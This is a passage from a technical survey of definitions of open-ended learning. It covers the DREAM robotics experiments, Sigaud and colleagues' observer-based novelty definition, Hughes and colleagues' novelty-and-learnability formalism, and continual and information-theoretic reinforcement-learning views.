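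The system learned its states by combining three objectives, each of which fails alone. A network that predicts which action the robot took between two images learns the position of the hand but not that of the button, which the robot does not control. A network that compresses and reconstructs images (an auto-encoder) captures whatever is visually prominent. It needed more than ten dimensions to represent the button's two-dimensional position properly. A network that predicts rewards learns only to recognise the moment of success. Doncieux and colleagues assigned one part of the state to the first objective and another part to the other two, to reduce interference between the objectives.

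They then trained a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for three million steps with each kind of state. The correlation in the last column measures how well the states match the true positions:

| What the learner received | Mean reward | Mean correlation with true positions |
|---|---|---|
| True positions | 4.92 | 1 |
| States learned with the split objectives | 4.90 | 0.72 |
| States learned with labels for the true positions | 4.89 | 0.76 |
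| States from an auto-encoder | 4.84 | 0.58 |
| Raw pixels | 4.78 | – |
| Random features of the image | 2.17 | 0.59 |

The learned states and the raw pixels both did almost exactly as well as the true positions. The standard errors were between 0.10 and 0.15, so the gap of 0.12 between learned states and raw pixels could easily be chance. Training speed is better evidence for the learned states. Training with them approached its best performance sooner than training with the other states learned without labels, and about as quickly as training with the true positions. The correlations are a poor guide to usefulness, because random features scored slightly higher than the auto-encoder but earned less than half the reward.

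On images from Baxter, a real two-armed robot, the learned states had a correlation of 0.82 with the true hand position, compared with 0.69 for the auto-encoder. The button stayed in one place in that test. In both cases the researchers chose the task, the rewards and the actions, which were small movements along three axes, so the robot built only its states.

### Learning what can be moved, and how

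For harder tasks, random movement does not produce enough useful images. The DREAM researchers therefore had a robot first find out which parts of a scene it can affect. A program divides the camera's view into small regions. The robot pushes one, compares the scene before and after, and labels the region according to whether anything moved. A classifier learns from these labels and helps choose the next region to push. On a toy workbench with three movable cars, the classifier's map of movable parts began to make sense after about 50 pushes. Separate maps for pushing, lifting and pressing combine into one that marks, for example, small objects as liftable and large ones as only pushable.

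In this step, the researchers supplied the pushes, lifts and presses, as well as the method for detecting a change. The robot learned where these actions work but did not invent them. Asymptotically end-to-end learning allows a robot to start with prepared movements, but it is an open question whether this robot can stop relying on them.

The next module expands the robot's range of movements by quality-diversity search, described in the previous section and run here in simulation. For throwing a ball, the researchers defined the outcome as the spot where it lands and preferred throws that needed little torque. For moving a joystick, they defined it as the stick's final position and preferred movements that still worked after a small disturbance. The search found an average of 14,473 different throws, compared with 1,085 when the same number of movements were tried at random. For the joystick,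 it found 15,532 different movements, compared with 34 at random.

Random search is a weak baseline, especially with the joystick, which an arm moving at random will rarely touch. The counts do show that the search covered both outcome spaces densely, but the researchers, not the robot, chose those spaces and decided that landing spots were worth distinguishing.

A throw that works in simulation may miss in reality. To correct it, the robot looks at stored throws similar to the one it tried and estimates how changes in the movement alter the outcome. If θ stands for the parameters of the movement and b for the outcome, the estimate is a matrix J for which

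Δb ≈ J · Δθ

The robot uses this relation in reverse to work out how to correct a movement from the error in its outcome. In a one-dimensional case, if nearby throws suggest that one extra unit of speed carries the ball two metres further, a throw that lands 20 centimetres short needs a tenth of a unit more speed. In simulations with a deliberately large mismatch, four or fewer corrections were enough in 89% of cases for throwing but only 31% for the joystick. On the real robot, only 8 of 50 trials with random targets needed a correction, and one was enough each time. This is good evidence that skills learned in simulation can work on a physical robot, though people had chosen the form of the robot's movements.

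### Redescribing actions and transferring knowledge

The repertoire stores only one or a few throws for each target, so an obstacle can block all of them. DREAM's clearest case of redescribing actions addresses this by training a generative adversarial network on the stored throws. In such a network, one neural network, the generator, produces examples, and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator takes a target and some random numbers and returns the 15 parameters of a throw. Different random numbers give different throws at the same target, so the robot can keep sampling until one avoids the obstacle. In one illustration, an underhand throw fails and an overhead throw succeeds.

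The researchers measured the probability that the robot would hit the target at least a given number of times in ten throws, averaged over many targets and obstacle positions. Redescription raised this probability for several of these thresholds, and the robot no longer needs to store the whole repertoire. But every generated throw still consists of the same 15 parameters, so the new action space makes good throws easier to find without adding movements the old parameters could not express.

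The researchers tested transfer between tasks, the second part of the DREAM definition, mainly on three simulated arm tasks: pushing an object, throwing a ball and striking a ball. Each policy was a neural network that turned the arm's joint readings into torques. They stacked the weights of the pushing and throwing networks and factored them into a shared part and a small vector for each task. To learn striking, the system alternated between learning a new vector and adjusting the shared part. It learned faster than a network trained from scratch and faster than a randomly chosen old policy that was copied and trained further.

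Stacking weights requires the networks' layers to be the same size, which is easiest when all tasks share their inputs and outputs. The clearest evidence of transfer in DREAM therefore comes from a setting where the robot did not have to build new state and action spaces for each task. This fits poorly with the theory that an agent must build its own.

Another module helps the robot recall which knowledge fits a situation. When a state description, a reward and a policy occur together and something valuable happens, the system links them in a "context node". It also learns "perceptual nodes", each covering a range of situations in which the same response works. A Baxter robot that practised putting objects into baskets formed nodes that people could interpret as "the object is within reach", "the object is out of reach" and "the object is on the wrong side, so change hands", although nobody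 had given it these categories. Also in DREAM, robots that shared skills learned faster and ended up performing better than robots learning alone, though the whole group tended to converge on one set of skills.

The DREAM researchers tested these modules separately, so no robot went through the entire sequence from raw data to objects, skills, new states and new tasks. They left out the part of the architecture that would decide which module to run when, and they describe the whole as a partial implementation and a first proof of concept. There are working examples of several steps in lifelong learning, but a person chose their order and connected them.

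### Objections from inside the group

In 2023, Sigaud and colleagues raised several objections to the 2018 framework, which four of the eight authors (Sigaud, Doncieux, Duro and Perrin-Gilbert) had co-written. They credit it as the only explicit attempt to define open-ended learning they had found. They also note that, unlike every multitask framework they know, it gives each task its own states and actions.

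One objection is that an agent's designers cannot supply reward functions in advance for tasks that nobody can anticipate. Sigaud and colleagues read the framework as giving each task its own reward function from outside the agent.

The distinction between an observed reward and a reward function is a partial answer. The designer does not need to know about watering, because the owner can press the button when the fern gets water and leave the robot to work out the reward function. But the designer must still decide that a button press counts as reward, and someone has to be there to press it, so a robot left alone gets no reward. An owner who comes home after two weeks and is pleased to find the fern alive gives a single reward for hundreds of actions, most of which had nothing to do with the fern.

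Sigaud and colleagues also object that the 2018 framework derives goals and motivations from reward, whereas in most work on intrinsic motivation the agent first picks a goal and then rewards itself for reaching it. This difference is only partial, because Doncieux and colleagues describe the rewards for learning motor skills as intrinsic, so a robot practising to tilt the can to various angles sets its own targets. But the overall process still aims at rewards from tasks.

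Their most serious objection is that "it is in no way obvious" why an agent would need redescription to be an open-ended learner. They accept that redescription can help, and cite the argument that a task becomes easier once the agent ignores all irrelevant sensations and actions. But something can help an agent learn without being part of the definition of open-ended learning, just as a good memory helps people learn languages without being part of the definition of speaking one.

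Defenders of the framework can argue from efficiency. If a robot with one fixed description would need several lifetimes to learn its tenth chore, then robots must in practice be able to change their descriptions. Whether a robot would need that long is an empirical question, and the DREAM button task does little to settle it. Raw pixels earned nearly the same reward as learned states, but the task was simple and did not test a long series of chores, where a good description should help most.

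It is also unclear what counts as redescription. A neural network trained on raw images automatically builds its own internal descriptions in its middle layers. If these count, almost any deep-learning robot meets the condition. Doncieux and colleagues want explicit representations in the form of MDPs, which a robot can reuse and a person can inspect. This much stronger condition is harder to defend as necessary, because a network that learned to water plants without forming a separate MDP would still have learned the task.

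The 2020 definition avoids much of this trouble. Under it, open-ended learning means learning unforeseen tasks and transferring knowledge between them, so redescription becomes a hypothesis about how to achieve it. A robot that kept learning new chores with fixed states and actions would be an open-ended learner, and would be evidence against the hypothesis.

Sigaud and colleagues also think earlier definitions fail to isolate what is specific to open-ended learning, because they tie it to a long list of desirable properties, such as autonomy, intrinsic motivation and abstraction. They prefer a single core property, endless novelty, to which researchers can add others. They list redescription among the things to add in future work.

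### The programme since 2023

*The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) adopts and extends the 2018 view. It treats the spaces of states, actions and tasks in an open-ended setting as unbounded, possibly with infinitely many dimensions. Other work has focused on what a robot needs besides redescription.

Romero, Bellas and Duro (2023) set out a goal they call lifelong open-ended learning autonomy (LOLA) in *A Perspective on Lifelong Open-Ended Learning Autonomy for Robotics through Cognitive Architectures*. A LOLA robot has to find its own goals in domains its designer did not know, learn to achieve them, and keep building on what it has learned as the domains change. Sigaud and colleagues welcomed the separation of open-ended learning from lifelong learning and autonomy, but noted that LOLA still relies on the 2018 definition for open-ended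 learning.

Romero and colleagues compared seventeen cognitive architectures, which are designs for combining perception, memory, learning and decisions in one agent. They looked for a motivational system that discovers goals, a memory that links knowledge to the contexts where it applies, learning during operation, and some form of attention. No architecture had all four. Many relied on goals that the designer had set, and where the memory linked knowledge to contexts, the designer had usually made the links by hand.

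They also found that every architecture assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that the designer would provide suitable state spaces. No one had yet solved the problem of how a robot should decide when its current representation is inadequate and it should look for a better one. Five years after the 2018 paper, none of the architectures meant to produce autonomous robots had adopted its central idea.

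*Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues, 2025) took a step in that direction with a robot that had to weigh fruit and sort it into baskets. Neural networks learned the category of situations in which a given behaviour succeeds. Once a category was reliable, the robot made reaching it a new goal, and then looked for the situations that lead there. It also compared its goals and categories to find out whether something it had learned earlier could serve as an intermediate step. For example, if "accept the fruit" works only when the scale is active, then activating the scale is a useful goal.

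In simulation, with ten runs for each method, the robot learned to classify a fruit in about 5 steps, with reward only at the end. A version that could only work backwards from the final goal needed about 11 steps, and a robot rewarded for every useful step needed 4. The researchers helped the robot by arranging the earlier phases to teach useful pieces of the task.

The robot formed new categories such as "a fruit is in either gripper", which is a modest kind of redescription. But it built them from ten numbers that the researchers had selected, including the position and size of the nearest fruit, and it acted through eight behaviours that they had written. If the job had depended on ripeness, the robot could not have built a category for it from those ten numbers.

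The largest continuation is PILLAR-Robots, a European project whose stated aim is to build robots that set their own goals while still meeting people's needs. ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots* gives the project's dates as October 2022 to September 2026. A curious robot that explores whatever interests it can spend its limited time on things that are useless to its owner, and the project tries to address this problem.

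*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) adds a layer between people's wishes and the robot's goals. A purpose is what the user or designer wants, such as fruit sorted into containers. A desire is the robot's internal version of that purpose, and it stays the same from place to place. In each new place, the robot has to find the specific states that satisfy the desire, such as bananas in a basket in one kitchen and apples in a pot in another. The designer builds in some desires, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robot acquires others from its user.

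This answers the objection about rewards more completely. A designer who does not know about watering can still build in a way for the robot to learn what its owner wants, and the robot can then derive its own rewards when the owner is away. But the robot may misunderstand the purpose, or attach a correctly understood purpose to the wrong states, for example by keeping the soil damp until the fern rots. Baldassarre and colleagues name both problems as open challenges.

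Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested part of the idea on a simulated arm surrounded by three coloured cubes and two boxes. A user gave a spoken purpose, such as learning to manipulate blue objects, and a language model picked out the relevant objects in the scene. While exploring, the arm started near one of these objects. It earned equal rewards for situations it could not yet predict, for being within 15 centimetres of the object, and for lifting it at least 5 centimetres. The researchers tested the arm on 24 specific goals only after this exploration.

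The arm did better than two earlier methods that explore without a purpose on goals involving the chosen cube, but somewhat worse on goals involving other objects. It also learned to put the cube into a box, which the earlier methods did not begin to learn. The researchers ran each condition with a purpose three times, and they had to rebuild one of the earlier methods because its code was not available. The arm worked with small camera images and changes in joint angles throughout, so the test concerns which tasks a robot should practise and does not show whether it can build new action spaces.

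PILLAR-Robots has continued to work on how robots can acquire representations suited to their environment and purpose. *Purposeful Intrinsically motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots*, the European Commission's CORDIS page on the project's results, lists a first and a final report on methods for doing this. The project also planned demonstrations in food handling, educational entertainment and shops or factories, and by March 2025 it had begun tests in real settings.

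The idea of assembling what a task requires when it arrives has also spread to robots that use language models. *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that detects when none of its stored methods covers a task, organises its own learning, and saves the result as a reusable unit. Each unit contains a procedure, the settings the robot learned, and information about when the procedure applies, and serves much the same purpose as DREAM's context nodes.

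## The view that open-endedness is endless novelty to an observer

Sigaud and colleagues define a process as anything that generates items over time (they call the items "tokens"), and an observer as a person or an algorithm that judges whether an item is new. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process generates an item that this observer finds new. The definition sets no limit on the time between new items and no conditions on how the process generates them. For example, a robot that stores a reusable unit for every task it could not handle before would be open-ended to an observer who finds each unit new, as long as unfamiliar tasks keep arriving.

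### One property on its own

Researchers had used "open-ended" for different things. Some meant an environment that keeps producing harder problems. Others, such as Juyang Weng, who wanted robots to develop mentally over their lifetimes, meant a learner that keeps growing. The single property that Sigaud and colleagues chose can belong to either. It also lets researchers ask whether intrinsic motivation makes a learner open-ended, much as Channon wanted to be able to ask about complexity.

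Sigaud and colleagues' definition has the same logical form as an earlier one. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) calls a system open-ended, relative to a chosen measure of complexity, if for every time there is a later time at which the system is more complex. Sigaud and colleagues replace the measure with an observer, who decides what counts as new.

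Sigaud and colleagues also wanted to separate open-ended learning from continual learning. David Abel and colleagues had defined a continual learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. Sigaud and colleagues point out that an agent can do this by switching forever among a finite set of policies. Suppose the owner of our household robot rearranges the furniture every spring and puts it back every autumn. A robot with too little memory for both layouts has to relearn a layout twice a year, so it never stops learning even though it does nothing new after the first year.

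Their definition excludes this robot because it implies that an open-ended process must generate unboundedly many distinct items. Suppose the process has generated n distinct items by time t. By definition, a new one will arrive later, making at least n + 1. Repeating the argument N times gives at least n + N, so a process that can generate only finitely many distinct items is not open-ended. The proof assumes that the observer remembers earlier items. An observer who forgets old tricks could find a robot with only ten tricks endlessly novel.

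The items can be almost anything, including policies, reward functions, whole MDPs or action spaces. Building new state and action spaces, which Doncieux and colleagues made the core of open-ended learning, is therefore one of several ways to be open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues focus on goals. They call a goal-conditioned learning problem open-ended if its goals come from an open-ended process, and an agent open-ended if it uses goals from such a process. They expect open-endedness to be hardest for a purely autotelic agent, which must discover every new goal without help.

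### Counting, speeds and new kinds of goal

Sigaud and colleagues give two examples of how easily a problem can meet this definition. In the first, the goal is to count to a number N that keeps growing. In the second, a robot has to travel at a target speed, and each new target is a little closer to its top speed. The targets never run out because there are infinitely many speeds below the top speed.

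The novelty in the second example depends heavily on how small a difference in speed the observer can detect. Suppose the top speed is 2 metres per second, the first target is 1, and each later target halves the remaining gap to the top speed, giving 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. An observer who can only detect differences of at least a centimetre per second finds the seventh target (about 1.984) new, but not the eighth (about 1.992) or any after it. Counting is harder to dismiss in this way, since each new number differs from all the earlier ones by at least 1.

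One remedy is to have the observer count only items that are "substantially" or "interestingly" new. Those adverbs then need defining, and the word "interesting" raised a similar problem in the Tokyo list of kinds of open-ended evolution.

The other remedy distinguishes problems by where their goals come from. In a first-order problem, all goals come from one goal space. In a second-order problem, one open-ended process keeps generating new goal spaces, and another keeps generating goals within each. If the robot's goals are positions for the watering can, it can invent new positions forever, but every goal will be about where the can is. If it later forms goals about how damp the soil is, and then about how long cut flowers last, it faces a second-order problem. These goals need states that record dampness or wilting, so this version brings back much of what Doncieux and colleagues wanted.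 It treats this as an extra grade of open-endedness that a learner may or may not reach.

Sigaud and colleagues concede that second-order problems can be trivial too. For example, an agent could have goals about the position of one cube, then two cubes, then three.

Some researchers don't accept first-order novelty as evidence of open-endedness. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, describes a definition by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues that sorts novelty much as Taylor does. Under this definition, a system is open-ended only if it keeps producing novelties that change the observer's model or concepts, so counting would not qualify. Stepney concludes that many simulations cannot be open-ended because their fixed code determines the space of possibilities in advance.

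Another gap in Sigaud and colleagues' definition, which they call its main limitation, is that it does not require performance to improve. A robot that sets itself a new goal every morning and fails at all of them is open-ended under this definition. They leave adding competence, abstraction and creativity to future work.

### Extrapolating the count of new goals

No one can watch a robot forever, and Sigaud and colleagues quote an early version of this problem from A. V. Reader, who argued in 1969 that nobody could prove a machine intelligent by comparing it with people task by task, because the range of human tasks is infinite. One practical alternative is to let a robot explore freely and then test it on tasks it did not know about, but Sigaud and colleagues accept that this does not evaluate open-endedness itself.

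They therefore propose counting the new goals that an agent discovers or masters over its life and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total grows logarithmically, linearly or ever faster, but not if it levels off towards a constant.

This test can fail even with perfect data. Suppose two robots have learned the following numbers of goals after t weeks:

- Robot A: 100·ln(1 + t/100)
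- Robot B: t/(1 + t/200)

The first formula grows without limit, while the second never passes 200. Both robots start by learning about one goal a week and slow down at almost the same rate:

| Weeks | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.23 | 18.18 |
| 200 | 109.9 | 100.0 |
| 1,000 | 239.8 | 166.7 |
| 10,000 | 461.5 | 196.1 |

After 20 weeks, each has learned 18 goals. The totals first differ by a whole goal at about week 65. Even after 200 weeks, a gap of ten goals is weak evidence, because if new goals arrive at random, a total of around 100 will often be ten higher or lower.

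A straight line can also mislead. Suppose a robot's goals are arrangements of three coloured cubes on a grid of 100 squares, with at most one cube to a square. There are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 arrangements. A robot that masters ten new ones a day will take about 265 years to master them all, and its curve will be straight all that time. Anyone who knows how the robot generates its goals can work out this limit, so it helps to look at the mechanism as well as the curve.

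An owner may also have little reason to care whether a robot is open-ended. Robot A is open-ended by this definition, but it needs more than 42,000 years to reach its thousandth goal. Over ten years it learns about 182 goals and Robot B learns about 144, a modest difference. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that, because agents have finite lives, a finite set of goals might in practice pass for an open-ended one.

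### Adding learnability

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind also define open-endedness relative to an observer, but they define "new" as hard for the observer to predict. The observer must also be able to learn from what the system produces, so that its surprises make sense in retrospect. Hughes and colleagues argue that any AI able to outperform people across a wide range of tasks must be open-ended in this sense.

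A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, policies or scientific papers. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ ] is its average over chance. The system is novel if:

for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

If the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be an artifact further ahead that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if:

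for all T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if its later artifacts are increasingly hard to predict from what the observer has seen so far, but any given later artifact becomes easier to predict as the observer sees more of the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics. The student would struggle to predict Maxwell's equations and would find quantum mechanics even more surprising, but reading the earlier work would make the later work easier to anticipate.

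They use a television to explain why both conditions are needed. If it shows random noise, the observer gradually learns how the dots are distributed. After that, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the novelty condition isn't met. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary pattern of noise, each switch is a surprise, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the learnability condition isn't met. Under the definition of Sigaud and colleagues, by contrast, an observer who compared images dot by dot could find plain noise endlessly new.

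Whether counting still meets the definition depends on how the observer makes predictions. An observer who has learned the rule predicts every number exactly and finds no novelty. Another observer might predict that every future number will be the average of the numbers so far. After seeing 1 to t, this observer's error on a later number T is T − (t + 1)/2, which grows with T and shrinks as t grows. Both conditions hold, so counting is open-ended to this observer.

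Dull systems can pass with a good observer too. Take a counter that goes up or down by one each day on the toss of a coin. The best prediction for any future day is the counter's present value, and the expected squared error is the number of days ahead:

| Days seen so far | Error for day 20 | Error for day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 |

The error grows from left to right, as novelty requires, and shrinks from top to bottom, as learnability requires. A coin and a counter therefore count as an open-ended system. Hughes and colleagues mention that subtracting an estimate of pure chance from the loss may help in practice. This would exclude the counter, since all of its error comes from chance, so it seems better to build the subtraction into the definition.

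The choice of loss also determines what the observer finds interesting. For example, a research student ignores a paper's font and studies its method. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the loss without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the real artifacts and invent more rewarding ones.

They admit that their learnability condition is strict. If the robot repeats yesterday's chores for a single day, the observer may learn nothing that day, which would violate the condition. They suggest a weaker version, in which the loss only has to be likely to fall as the observer sees more.

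### Systems that are open-ended for a while

People have limited time and memory, so Hughes and colleagues also define finite open-endedness. A system is finitely open-ended, with time horizon τ, if it meets the novelty and learnability conditions for all t and T before τ. A person reading Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order might find them both surprising and learnable until they start to forget earlier ones. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder, so a longer reading history no longer helps.

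*Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* describes the biosphere, the best natural example of open-endedness, as finite but "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales.

Even with a finite horizon τ, the observer must extrapolate. The novelty condition requires the last artifact before τ to be followed by a less predictable one, which the observer will never see.

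Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to several systems, with people as the observers:

- AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go, counts as open-ended. The artifacts are its successive policies during training. They contain moves that professionals would rarely play but that win, and people who study them do better against the program. Later policies still beat them. The limit is that AlphaGo can do nothing but play Go.
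- AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of variants of tasks in a simulated 3D world, counts as open-ended for about a month of training. Over that time it surprises people by succeeding at ever more complex held-out tasks. Then the novelty starts to level off, because both the tasks and the agent's neural network are limited.
- POET, which evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that cross them, also counts. Random changes produce unexpected terrains, but each change is small, so a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to its features. It will stop being open-ended once its agents can cross every terrain that its settings can describe.

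Hughes and colleagues judge that large models trained on fixed data are not open-ended for any observer who can model that data. The data must be learnable, since the model learned it, and once the observer has learned it too, the model's output is no longer novel, as with the noisy television. Such a model can still seem open-ended to a person who cannot hold so much in memory, but its limits show in narrower tasks, such as planning. Hughes and colleagues add that developers retrain models on new data, so the data is not really fixed, and that a model could in principle combine ideas from its prompt in open-ended ways if something outside it checked the results.

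The argument has a weakness even for models that fit the description. An observer can know the short, fixed rules of Go perfectly and still be unable to predict AlphaGo, because AlphaGo adds a great deal of search. A fixed starting point therefore does not by itself settle whether a system is open-ended. The comparison is also uneven, because Hughes and colleagues judge AlphaGo by the sequence of policies it goes through in training, but judge language models by what they produce after training. A finished AlphaGo that no longer learns has a fixed policy too, and an observer who had fully learned that policy would find nothing new in its games.

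### Agents that learn by reinforcement and use tools

The leading agents of 2025 and 2026 fit the description poorly. Developers train them further by reinforcement learning, often on tasks whose results a program can check, and let them search the web and run code. Hughes and colleagues had listed reinforcement learning, self-improvement with tools and automatically generated tasks as paths to open-endedness.

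Such a model plausibly qualifies as open-ended if one judges it by its successive versions during training, as they judged AlphaGo. New abilities appear that people did not predict, and studying one version helps people understand the next. The limit is likely to resemble AdA's, since novelty will fade when the training tasks run out or when the checking program cannot recognise a new kind of success.

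*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) focuses on limits of this kind, which it calls the vocabulary gap and the verifier gap. It examines whether self-modifying systems and automated research agents can revise their own basic concepts, search space and standards of success, or only solve tasks within their existing ones. It calls Hughes and colleagues' definition behavioural because that definition is based only on the stream of output. AlphaGo meets the definition although its rules and standard of success never change.

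An agent that no longer trains but uses tools is a harder case. Its output can stay new for years because the web it searches keeps changing. But some of that novelty comes from the web, just as a weather report is new every morning without the forecaster learning anything. The observer sees only the combined output and cannot separate the web's contribution from the agent's. The 2024 conclusion still holds for a model trained once and used without tools or memory. For an agent connected to the world, the answer depends on whether the system includes only the agent or also its sources and the people who retrain it.

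Some researchers now use the definition to describe their own training methods. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) train an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in two simulated games, one about cooking and one about gathering food. The method alternates between generating teammates with whom the agent does badly compared with their best possible partner, and training the agent to do better with them. An extra term in the objective keeps the teammates competent, because the agent would learn little from teammates that sabotage the team.

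Wang and colleagues call the method open-ended because it keeps generating teammates that are novel and learnable for the agent. The observer here is the learner itself. Hughes and colleagues allow this but call such a learner a "proxy observer" because it is no longer outside the system. The method searches for teammates that the agent handles badly but can learn to handle, which is close to requiring both novelty and learnability. It might not look open-ended to a person, who could find later cooking partners much like earlier ones.

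### Whose novelty counts

Critics object that a property which changes with the observer is not really a property of the system. Hughes and colleagues accept that open-endedness depends on the observer. They give the example of a system that designs aircraft. Its designs are novel but not learnable to a mouse, both novel and learnable to a student of aerospace engineering, and learnable but no longer novel to a superintelligent alien. Similarly, an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go never finds a new version of a Go program novel, and an average player eventually can no longer learn from new versions.

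They first reply that the question becomes objective once researchers fix the observer. If the observers are people, researchers can measure how well people predict the system's next artifacts. The observer could also be a language model or a standard learning algorithm. This reply works, but a claim of open-endedness is then incomplete unless it specifies the observer, and results with different observers are hard to compare.

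Their second reply is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree. This would follow if good prediction always approaches Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to simpler ones. But such an ideal predictor eventually learns to predict any sequence that a deterministic program generates, including a training run with a fixed random seed. The reasonable observers would therefore agree that such a run is not open-ended, however much it surprised people. Real observers with limited computing power would still disagree, so the first reply is more useful.

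### Doubts about detection

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that open-endedness can be measured in the usual way. Any measure rests on a model of how a system behaves, and an open-ended system will eventually stop fitting that model, which makes the measure invalid. They think researchers should try to understand the mechanisms, not just measure the result.

Stepney and Hickinbotham tested this on Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which molecules are small programs that copy one another. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, explain that the pair began with measures that suit any evolving system, but then had to develop measures specific to Stringmol to analyse some of the ways its molecules evolved to resist parasites. Stepney has since said more generally that the tools for analysing open-ended systems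 must themselves be open-ended.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, argues that most definitions of open-endedness share the problem Ackley raised with activity counters, which is that researchers must say beforehand what matters.

Hughes and colleagues reply that measuring open-endedness is important and that an outside observer makes it possible. Their observer answers part of the objection because it keeps updating its model as new artifacts arrive, but its loss has to stay fixed. If the loss scores only where objects end up, the observer will not detect that the robot has learned to tell a thirsty plant from a sick one. Human observers are much better suited to this because they can notice kinds of novelty they never thought to look for, but they are slow and inconsistent, and they tire.

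Other researchers respond by improving the measurements. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), which uses a simulation of lifelike patterns, treats the dispute over definitions as a sign that the field needs more robust metrics. Channon has combined five analysis methods into a procedure that tests for continuing adaptive novelty and growing complexity.

de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, looked for the same kind of open-endedness in a simulated tree of life, using the activity statistics that Bedau and colleagues introduced. Total activity grew without bound. They counted the simulated creatures' genes, so any novelty that leaves the genes unchanged would not appear in the figures.

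## The view that an open-ended learner must keep gaining useful information

Neither of the observer-based definitions requires the agent to get better at anything. Researchers in reinforcement learning have instead started from reward, asking when an agent that keeps learning will earn more reward than one that stops. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) call a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. A game with fixed rules is usually not continual in this sense, because an agent that has mastered it can keep the same policy without losing reward.

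### Agents that never stop learning

Abel and colleagues describe an agent purely by its behaviour, as a function that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives a probability to each possible next action. They choose a set of simple agents, called an agent basis, which might contain every agent that one neural network can produce with different weights. A learning rule, such as the usual training procedure for networks, picks a member of the basis after each new experience. An agent stops learning if it reaches a point after which it always behaves like one fixed member of the basis. A problem is continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

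Abel and colleagues give the example of a world with ten hidden versions, each with its own layout and rewards. At every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world switches version, and the agent cannot see which version is active. The basis consists of policies that usually take the action with the highest estimated value and act at random 15% of the time. No single policy of this kind is best in all ten versions, so the best agents must keep changing. The researchers compared two forms of Q-learning over 250 runs. One kept adjusting its estimates by the same proportion, and the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped. The first earned more reward, which they call unsurprising.

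Sigaud and colleagues objected that such an agent may switch forever among a finite set of policies, like the robot that relearns two furniture layouts every year. They add that the best agent might learn every configuration once and then stop, unless it forgets. Whether that counts as stopping depends on the basis. Suppose an agent stores ten policies, works out from recent rewards which version of the world is active, and uses the matching policy. Relative to a basis of simple policies, it never stops learning, because it keeps switching among them. If the basis also includes policies with memory, the whole procedure is one policy in the basis, and the agent has finished learning.

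Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every problem that is continual under their definition stops being continual under some other choice of basis. They reply that any definition of learning probably needs such a reference point, and that memory and computing power limit the choice in practice. This is a fair reply for a robot whose network has a fixed size, but it means that a problem can be continual because the agent is small, even if the world contains little variety.

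Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, think that most agents in real use are small in this sense, since the world is too complex for them to represent fully. They exempt a checkers program that has provably solved the game. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Its developers retrain it on users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. With this training, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%. This is good evidence that continued learning is useful, but it does not show that the system acquires new kinds of behaviour, because the benefit could come from keeping up with changing code and users.

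*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the goal of continual learning as the highest average reward over an unlimited future, given a fixed amount of computing. Under this definition, forgetting information does no harm if it will never matter again, so our robot can forget the layout of a flat that its owner has moved out of.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) measures how much an agent's experience affects it. It defines plasticity as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its later actions, and *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) derives an equation for maximising it directly. This measure includes useless information as well as useful information. A robot that waved its arm in time with the radio would have high plasticity, even though the movement wouldn't help it water a fern.

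### Information that raises the reward

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, count only the information that an agent needs to earn more reward. They object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without improving. They say that both earlier definitions require novelty and learnability, although only Hughes and colleagues require learnability.

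Their theory concerns bandits, problems in which an agent picks an action each round and receives a reward. The reward depends on the action, on hidden facts about the environment (θ) and usually on random noise. Actions affect later rounds only through what the agent learns from them. A probability distribution over θ represents what the agent's designer believes at the start.

The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs to earn ρ on average:

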